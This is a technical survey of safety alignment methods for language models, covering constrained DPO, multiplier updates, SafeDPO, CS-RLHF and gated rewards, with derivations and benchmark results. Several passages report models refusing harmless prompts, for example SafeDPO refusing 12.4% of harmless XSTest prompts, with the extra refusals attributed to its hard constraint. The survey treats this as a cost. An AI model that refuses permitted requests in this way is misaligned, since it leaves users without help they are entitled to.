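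They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model for harmlessness labels and use the log-ratio of $\pi_r$ in place of the unknown reward. The original reference model then cancels. For a safer response $y_s$ and a more harmful response $y_h$, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

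This is the loss in SACPO's harmlessness stage, but the procedure for choosing $\lambda$ is new. After each round, the algorithm samples responses from the policy and asks several annotators whether each response is safe. It converts the share of "unsafe" answers into a cost estimate and raises or lowers $\lambda$ accordingly. If all the annotators agree, the estimated cost is infinite. With ten annotators, this happens 28% of the time for a response whose true cost is 2, so a real implementation would need to cap the estimate.

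| Method | Models to train | How the multiplier is set |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, final policy | Updated during PPO |
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, final policy | Updated between rounds of DPO |
| One-shot | Two scoring models or policies, final policy | Calculated before the final training |
| SACPO | Helpfulness policy, final policy | Chosen in advance |
| Primal-dual DPO | Helpfulness policy, final policy | Fixed, or updated between rounds |

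#### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Collecting new human judgements in every round is expensive, so Du and colleagues tested two cheaper versions on Alpaca-7B. One fixes $\lambda$ at a value between 1 and 4. The other starts from the model trained with $\lambda = 2$ and updates the multiplier for 20 steps. It uses an existing cost model to score the responses, so it still relies on a third trained model.

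On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, primal-dual DPO with $\lambda$ fixed at 2, 3 or 4 did better than SACPO and about as well as P-SACPO. Beaver-v3, trained with three rounds of Safe RLHF, did better than all of them but needed much more memory. SACPO minimises the same loss as primal-dual DPO, so the difference in their results probably comes from training details. At $\lambda = 4$, primal-dual DPO even uses the same coefficient as the SACPO model in the comparison, but the learning rates and starting models differ.

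The helpfulness policy mattered surprisingly little. With $\lambda = 3$, training it on 1% of the data (about 270 pairs) lowered the final helpfulness score from 0.14 to −0.69 and raised the harmlessness score from 10.6 to 12.1.

Du and colleagues say that the adaptive version performs significantly better than P-SACPO, but P-SACPO does better in their detailed scores. Higher is better in both columns.

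| Version | Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $\lambda = 3$ | – | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive | 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive | 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive | 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

The main experiments use a limit of 1.495, where the fixed version scores much higher than the adaptive one on both measures. Unless the scores use different scales, the adaptive updates made the model worse. Relaxing the limit by 0.005 changed helpfulness by 5.7 points, which suggests that such a short run is very sensitive to its settings.

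### When the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier can overshoot even if each round finds the exact best policy. Suppose each update adds $\eta$ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. Near the right multiplier, the formula for $g''$ implies that each update multiplies the remaining error by

$$1 - \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\beta},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ is the average variance of cost among responses to the same prompt. In the example with responses A and B, the variance is 2 at the solution. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.04$, the factor is 0.2 and the error shrinks quickly. With $\eta = 0.12$ it is −1.4, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the same step size safe.

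C-DPO's results allow a rough check on a real model. Mean cost fell by about 33 per unit of $\lambda$ between $\lambda = 0$ and 0.4, and by about 15 per unit between 0.4 and 1. With the paper's step size of 0.04, each update would correct between 60% and 130% of the error. Oscillations grow only when an update corrects more than 200% of the error, which is consistent with the multiplier settling near 0.4. Doubling the step size could have made it unstable.

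When an algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier together, the multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting to earlier increases, and it may be far too high by the time the cost falls below the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with optimistic updates, which use recent gradients to anticipate the next one. It also describes an earlier method that avoids the oscillation by replacing the multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit.

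Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a similar alternating method converges when the objective is strongly concave in the variable optimised against the policy. The constrained objective is only linear in $\lambda$, so the proof does not cover it.

#### Multipliers near zero

In primal-dual DPO, a small multiplier also destabilises the policy update. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair of responses whose costs differ by 3. The target margin is relative to $\pi_r$, and its calculation assumes that labels occur in the proportions given by the Bradley-Terry model.

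| $\lambda$ | Coefficient $\beta/\lambda$ | Gradient weight at zero margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 120 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 | 0.3 |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches $\pi_r$, so there is less to change. But the gradient weight grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and the loss's maximum curvature in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$. A learning rate that works at $\lambda = 1$ can therefore overshoot badly at 0.01, at least with plain gradient descent. The algorithm as written allows $\lambda = 0$, where the loss is undefined. The implementation avoids this by updating $\log \lambda$, which keeps the multiplier positive but doesn't stop it from becoming very small. A developer could set a minimum for the multiplier, or use $\pi_r$ when it reaches zero.

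Large multipliers carry the opposite risk. A margin of 120 takes the policy a long way from $\pi_r$, and if every label is one-sided, minimising the loss keeps increasing the margin beyond that.

### What the guarantees cover

Du and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the violation of the limit shrink as the algorithm runs more rounds and collects more data. One error term falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, each with its own DPO run. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds. If half of those policies have an expected cost of 5 and the other half −5, the random choice meets a limit of zero on average. A developer who deploys the last policy may still get one that breaks the limit.

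The proof also treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, and searches only over policies that correspond to bounded rewards and costs. Its error bound grows with the square root of the number of table entries, so it is far too loose to be useful for a language model. The implementation drops the restriction on the search. Du and colleagues leave neural networks, for which the constrained problem may not be concave, to future work.

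The assumptions behind the other methods are also hard to verify. Du and colleagues point out that SACPO's guarantee depends on the gap between the chosen multiplier and the right one, and that this gap has no upper limit. The one-shot guarantee assumes that the true best policy also meets the cost limit according to the learned cost model.

#### Limits that hold only on average

Even a perfect solution can produce harmful responses, because the limit applies to the expected cost. In the example, the best policy gives response A, which has a cost of 2, a third of the time. Harmless prompts can also offset dangerous ones. If 90 prompts have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 9, the average is zero.

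C-DPO's best model had a mean cost of −0.58, but Liu and colleagues report a spread of 16.7. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the responses would be above the limit. In one sample, this model gave directions for smuggling goods across a border. Lowering $b$ makes such responses rarer but doesn't rule them out. SafeDPO instead applies a limit to each response.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

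Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier updates altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses reinforcement learning (PPO) to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - b\big),$$

with a KL penalty added in training. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds the limit.

The difference matters when $\lambda$ is too high. In the example with $\beta = 1$, a fixed multiplier of 5 would almost eliminate response A, although the limit allows it a third of the time. A penalty of 5 would leave A at exactly one third, because the penalty applies only when the policy exceeds the limit. In theory, any penalty of at least 0.90 gives the same result.

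Pandit and colleagues prove that the policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof omits the KL term and assumes that the best permitted policy has a reward of at least zero. If that reward could be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument would require the lower bound on $\lambda$ to be twice as large. They acknowledge that the limit still applies only to the expected cost.

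The penalty acts as a hard gate on the safety gradient, turning it on when the estimated cost is above the limit and off when it is below. Near the limit, noisy estimates can turn the gradient on and off repeatedly. This noise may also explain why a high penalty of $\lambda = 30$ made many responses much less helpful in one test, although all of them fell in the safe region. If some batches exceed the limit by chance, a large penalty keeps pushing down the cost of a policy that already meets the limit.

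CS-RLHF also has its own cost model, trained directly on safe and unsafe labels. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained one policy for each combination and asked people to judge the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
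| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the objective raised the share of safe responses by about six percentage points, and changing only the cost model raised it by eleven. The prompts came from the team's own dataset, which they built around weaknesses of the earlier cost model, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts. Pandit and colleagues leave a DPO version to future work. A developer building one would need a new loss on recorded pairs and would also have to keep sampling and scoring the policy's responses during training, because the penalty depends on the expected cost of its current responses.

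## All-or-nothing gates on the reward

A limit on the expected harm score allows some harmful responses if enough harmless ones offset them. A stricter approach is to test each response separately, for example with a safety label or an answer checker, and give no reward to any that fail.

### The gated reward and its best policy

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response passes the test and 0 if it fails. The gated reward counts the ordinary reward $r$ only for passing responses and gives every failing response the same score, $-M$:

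$$r_g(x,y) = g(x,y)\,r(x,y) - \big(1-g(x,y)\big)M.$$

With this reward, the RLHF objective has the usual kind of solution:

$$\pi_M(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ passes}, \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-M/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ fails}. \end{cases}$$

As $M$ grows, the second line shrinks to zero, leaving the ordinary optimum restricted to passing responses, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. This rescaling is possible only if the reference model gives some passing response a nonzero probability.

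The penalty need not be large. Suppose the reference model passes half the time, all passing responses have reward 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy then fails 0.67% of the time with $M = 0.5$ and 0.005% of the time with $M = 1$. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove a general bound for a similar reward, which subtracts a penalty $C$ from the ordinary reward of a failing response. If the reference model passes with probability at least $\delta$ on every prompt, the best policy fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ when

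$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the two logarithmic terms add only 1.15. A penalty slightly larger than the range of the rewards is therefore enough, even if the reference model rarely passes.

The effect of a flat penalty $-M$ depends on the reward model's zero point, whereas the effect of subtracting $C$ does not. Adding 100 to every Bradley-Terry reward leaves the ordinary optimum unchanged, but with a flat penalty the shift reaches only the passing responses and so changes the gated optimum. A developer who uses a flat penalty must first fix the zero point, or $M = 10$ could be harsh for one reward model and lenient for another.

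### Three kinds of pair

A pair's ideal margin is the difference between the two gated rewards, divided by $\beta$. It depends on which responses pass.

| Responses | Difference in gated reward | Ideal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ | $\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)/\beta$ |
| One passes | $r(y_{\text{pass}}) + M$ | about $M/\beta$ for large $M$ |
| Both fail | 0 | 0 |

If both responses pass, the original label stands. If only one passes, it becomes the preferred response whatever the original label was. With $M = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's ideal margin is about 100, and as $M$ grows without limit there is no finite target.

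If both responses fail the gate, neither is better. The best policy avoids both, but DPO can't learn this from the pair because its loss only compares the two responses with each other. Subtracting the same penalty from both ordinary rewards would be worse, since the penalty cancels and leaves the original preference. Given two sets of instructions for a scam, for example, DPO would then learn to favour the more useful one.

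### How a hard gate restores the unlimited push

When a gate decides every pass/fail pair the same way, the labels are one-sided, so the DPO loss has no finite optimum. A hard gate can therefore recreate the unlimited push on rejected responses that IPO, Bounded DPO and Gate-DPO were designed to stop. This conclusion is derived from the loss, not from experiments.

A finite penalty $M$ hardly helps if the developer uses it only to generate labels. With $M = 10$, the Bradley-Terry model would reverse about one label in 22,000, so a dataset of 27,000 pass/fail pairs would contain about one reversed label. Any given pair would almost certainly get the same label as with an infinite penalty.

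Nearly all of the ideal margin must also come from lowering the probability of the failing response. In the example where the reference model passes half the time, the best policy doubles the probability of each passing response, which raises its log-ratio to 0.69. With $M = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal margin is 100, so the failing response's log-ratio falls to about −99.3. In this simple model, a margin of only 6.9 would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 0.1%. The rest of the margin lowers the probability of a response that is already very unlikely, and the squeezing effect is strongest for such responses.

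### Which remedies help

The table compares several ways to train on a pass/fail pair, with $\beta = 0.1$. The initial push is the size of the loss's slope at zero margin.

| Treatment | Best margin | Initial push |
|---|---|---|
| DPO label | None | 0.05 |
| DPO label with an offset of 10 | None | 0.10 |
| Soft label, $M = 10$ | 100 | 0.05 |
| Soft label, $M = 1$ | 10 | 0.02 |
| Squared target, $M = 10$ | 100 | 2.0 |
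| Squared target, $M = 1$ | 10 | 0.2 |
| Drop the pair | – | 0 |

A bounded penalty works only if the loss depends on the penalty's size, as the soft-label and squared losses do. A squared target with a large $M$ causes another problem, because its initial gradient is ten times that of a pass/pass pair whose rewards differ by 1, so the gate would dominate the ordinary preferences. A small $M$ with a finite target avoids both problems, but the two responses can still lose probability together.

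A soft gate makes the target less sensitive to scoring errors near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and two responses with reward 0 score 0.71 and 0.69. A hard gate with $M = 10$ sets a margin of 100 between them, and a small scoring error can reverse the sign of that margin. With the soft gate $g = \sigma(10[\text{score} - 0.70])$, the margin is only 5. Clear passes and clear failures are still almost 100 apart, so a soft gate also needs a bounded penalty.

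Dropping fail/fail pairs loses little information if all failures are equally bad. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps these pairs, ranking every safe response above every unsafe one and the less helpful of two unsafe responses above the more helpful one. This lets DPO learn from the pair, but it also raises the probability of an unsafe response. Dropping pass/fail pairs removes the extreme margins, but it also removes the only comparisons that directly train the policy to pass.

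In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combine two of these remedies. They show that a safety penalty $C$ multiplies the ideal odds of a safe response over an unsafe one by $e^{C/\beta}$, and that training with a very large $C$ is numerically unstable. They therefore reverse labels that favour an unsafe response, drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and keep $C$ moderate in the loss. They report a better balance between safety and helpfulness than earlier methods.

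Their default loss doesn't bound the push, however. For a safe/unsafe pair, let $R = e^{C - \beta m}$. The weight on the gradient is proportional to

$$R^{\lambda+1} + R^{-\lambda},$$

where $\lambda > 0$ is a setting of the loss. The second term grows as the margin grows. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight at $\beta m = C + 5$ is 74 times its value at $\beta m = C$, whereas the weight of a logistic loss with the same offset would have fallen to about one seventy-fifth. If labels occurred in both orders, opposite pushes could balance. After the reordering, every safe/unsafe pair has only one order, so the formula implies an accelerating push.

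### SafeDPO

SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, applies a hard gate to DPO by giving unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, which forbids them. The method needs a helpfulness preference for each pair and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response, but no reward model, cost model or sampling during training.

The first step reorders the data:

1. If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
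2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
3. If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

The second step is DPO with an added safety margin $\Delta$. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, after the reordering. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m - (h_l - h_w)\Delta\big).$$

The extra term is zero when both responses are safe and $\Delta$ when the rejected one is unsafe.

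Kim and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ does not change the optimal policy, which gives unsafe responses zero probability with or without it. But no training run reaches that optimum, so $\Delta$ still affects the course of training. It offsets the margin in the loss rather than setting a target for it. With their settings of $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weight on a safe/unsafe pair is still 98% of its maximum at a margin of 60, where DPO's weight has fallen to 0.2%. The weight with $\Delta$ does not fall to half its maximum until the margin reaches 100.

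Kim and colleagues warn that a very large $\Delta$ keeps the weight almost constant, which turns the update into the unlikelihood training that produced degenerate text in the original DPO experiments. They found that $\Delta = 50$ reduced helpfulness and recommend values from 0 to 10.

#### Results on safety and refusal

The main experiment used a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model and about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model scored helpfulness on a scale where the fine-tuned starting model gets 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels gets 10. A cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe. The last two columns show results on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts, many of them superficially alarming, and 200 unsafe ones.

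| Method | Helpfulness | Safe responses | Harmless prompts refused | Safe on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 37.6% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| DPO, unsafe preferred responses removed | 9.1 | 49.8% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 1.2% | 84.5% |
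| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO was the safest method, but it refused harmless prompts about four times as often as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint, which makes the model more likely to refuse prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

Reordering the pairs mattered more than the margin. A model trained without the pairs whose preferred response was unsafe gave safe answers only half the time, and adding $\Delta = 10$ raised that share to 62%. SafeDPO swaps many of those pairs instead of discarding them, so it learns from comparisons in which the helpful but unsafe answer loses. Even with $\Delta = 0$, it was much safer than ordinary DPO. The margin did help DPO trained on harmlessness labels, where adding $\Delta = 10$ raised the share of safe responses from 77% to 94%.

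Human raters found little difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. They judged 43% of the starting model's responses safe but 86.8% helpful, because they were instructed to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked. GPT-4 tended to mark harmful answers as unhelpful and ranked SafeDPO the most helpful method. SafeDPO's clearest advantage over Safe RLHF is its training time, which was 23 minutes compared with nearly ten hours on the same hardware.

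#### The criticism by Du and colleagues

In their paper on primal-dual DPO, Du and colleagues object that SafeDPO learns about cost inefficiently, performs poorly, and has no guarantee for the policy that training produces. The first objection is partly justified, because SafeDPO ignores comparisons of how harmful two responses are and so counts mild and severe violations equally. The third is also fair, because Kim and colleagues' proofs describe optimal policies, not the result of training on finite data.

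The evidence for poor performance is weaker. Du and colleagues reran SafeDPO without the supervised fine-tuning on preference data that normally precedes it. They kept its published learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while their own method used a rate 30 times as high. Their main scores also came from an early pair of Beaver reward and cost models. Kim and colleagues show that these models strongly favour Safe RLHF, which was trained against very similar ones. SafeDPO scores 1.3 out of 10 for helpfulness with these models and Safe RLHF scores 10, but the gap almost disappears with other judges. Du and colleagues' method also beat SafeDPO when GPT-4 was the judge, but the training differences still make that comparison uneven.

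#### An independent test of displacement

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, provide more direct evidence on stability. They trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan. Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO were among the best at resisting harmful prompts, but they refused more harmless prompts and gave lower-quality answers. Models trained with IPO kept their answer quality but gained little safety. On Gemma 2, both DPO and SafeDPO considerably lowered the probability of the preferred responses.

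This agrees with the derivation, but it doesn't show that the gate caused the fall, because DPO without a gate had the same problem. SafeDPO also keeps pairs of two safe responses, including pairs of two refusals. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training on such pairs made models comply with more harmful requests. No one has tested whether they have this effect in SafeDPO, where many safe/unsafe pairs discourage such compliance.

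Suan has no safety gate. It adds a separate pull towards the reference model for each response, and the gradient weight of this pull is

$$\beta\left(\sigma(\rho) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the response's log-ratio. If a rejected response's probability keeps falling, the pull back up approaches $\beta/2$ while the push down fades to zero, so the two eventually balance. The pull also acts on a preferred response that has begun to fall. In the experiments, Suan came close to DPO's safety while refusing fewer harmless prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but used the published defaults for the other methods, which favours Suan.

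### Gated rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses gates, but it applies them to responses the policy has just generated. The three examples below limit the penalty or provide another signal when the gate provides none.

#### Safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a graded gate, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. One model scores a response's helpfulness $h$ and another its safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

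$$r = h \times s.$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$, so it earns no reward, however helpful it is. A borderline violation keeps part of its reward. A refusal can also score high on helpfulness if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. This matters because an unhelpful refusal, with $h = 0$, would earn no more than a dangerous answer.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with safe-completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completions model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful when its answers were safe, and its remaining violations were less severe. The supervised examples also differed between the two models, so the product reward may not explain the whole improvement.

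The product can differ by at most 1 between two responses, so if it were used as the reward in DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin would be at most 10.

#### FaithGate

In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) train a model to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan names the type of threat, if any, and commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. Their reward, FaithGate, gives full credit for a safe answer only if the plan is also correct. In the table, a safe answer means one that suits the prompt, so refusing a harmless request does not count as safe.

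| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

Jampani and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. They compared FaithGate with a weighted sum of the same component scores. FaithGate reduced successful attacks from 24.0% to 11.6% and refusals of harmless prompts from 11.0% to 2.0%. Leaks of protected text fell from 1.0% to 0.36%, a difference of only about two responses, since the test had 300 leakage prompts.

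Oddly, the table gives an unsafe answer a higher score than a safe one when the plan is wrong. The full reward adds separate scores for safety and helpfulness, which may correct the order. In reinforcement learning, a sampled response that earns +2 can also outweigh both. If a developer used only these gate scores to label DPO pairs, the unsafe answer would be preferred, and the label would not show that it scored only half a point higher.

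#### VeriGate

GRPO loses its signal when every sampled response to a prompt gets the same score. If a response passes with probability $p$ and the group has $G$ responses, this happens with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If each response has probability $p = 0.05$ of passing the gate, the chance that all eight responses get the same reward is 66%, almost always because all eight fail. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of problems in one mathematics dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. After an epoch of GRPO, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

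Agrawal and colleagues' method uses the answer checker alone whenever some sampled answers pass and others fail. A second model scores the reasoning steps only if every answer fails, so it can't override the checker. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the group's average. They report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the seven-billion-parameter model.

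The fallback step scores matched correctness reasonably well on an easier test, but many correct solutions got low scores on the harder dataset, where the fallback matters most.

### Which lessons carry over to DPO

Bounded, graded scores carry over to DPO most easily. A developer can score recorded responses with a product such as $h \times s$ and use the difference between two scores as a finite target. A finite target matters more in DPO than in reinforcement learning. In a simple model with freely adjustable logits, reinforcement learning pushes down a failing response in proportion to its current probability. With $M = 10$ and an average reward near zero, the push is about 0.1 for a response with probability 0.01, but only 0.00001 for one with probability 0.000001. DPO with an offset of 10 and $\beta = 0.1$ also starts with a push of 0.1, but the push stays almost unchanged until the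 margin approaches 100, even if the policy would never produce the response.

A large penalty causes a different problem in GRPO, which usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose three passing responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a fourth response fails and receives $-M$. The best passing response leads the worst by 1.35 standard deviations when $M = 1$, but by only 0.22 when $M = 10$. The larger penalty hardly changes how strongly GRPO discourages the failing response, but it shrinks the differences between the passing ones. DPO doesn't normalise rewards this way, so a value of $M$ that works in GRPO is a poor guide to a safe target for DPO.

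Instead of dropping fail/fail pairs, a developer could adapt VeriGate's fallback and give them a small target based on partial correctness. This is reasonable for two flawed mathematics solutions, since the better one may contain useful steps. It is riskier for two harmful answers, because DPO would directly raise the probability of one of them. A loss that only lowers the worse answer's probability would avoid that, but it would need protection against squeezing.

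A gate on recorded pairs tests only the answers in those pairs, so it does not check other harmful answers the model might produce. To catch new failures, a developer using DPO would still have to sample new answers between training rounds, run the gate's test on them, and build preference pairs from the failures.
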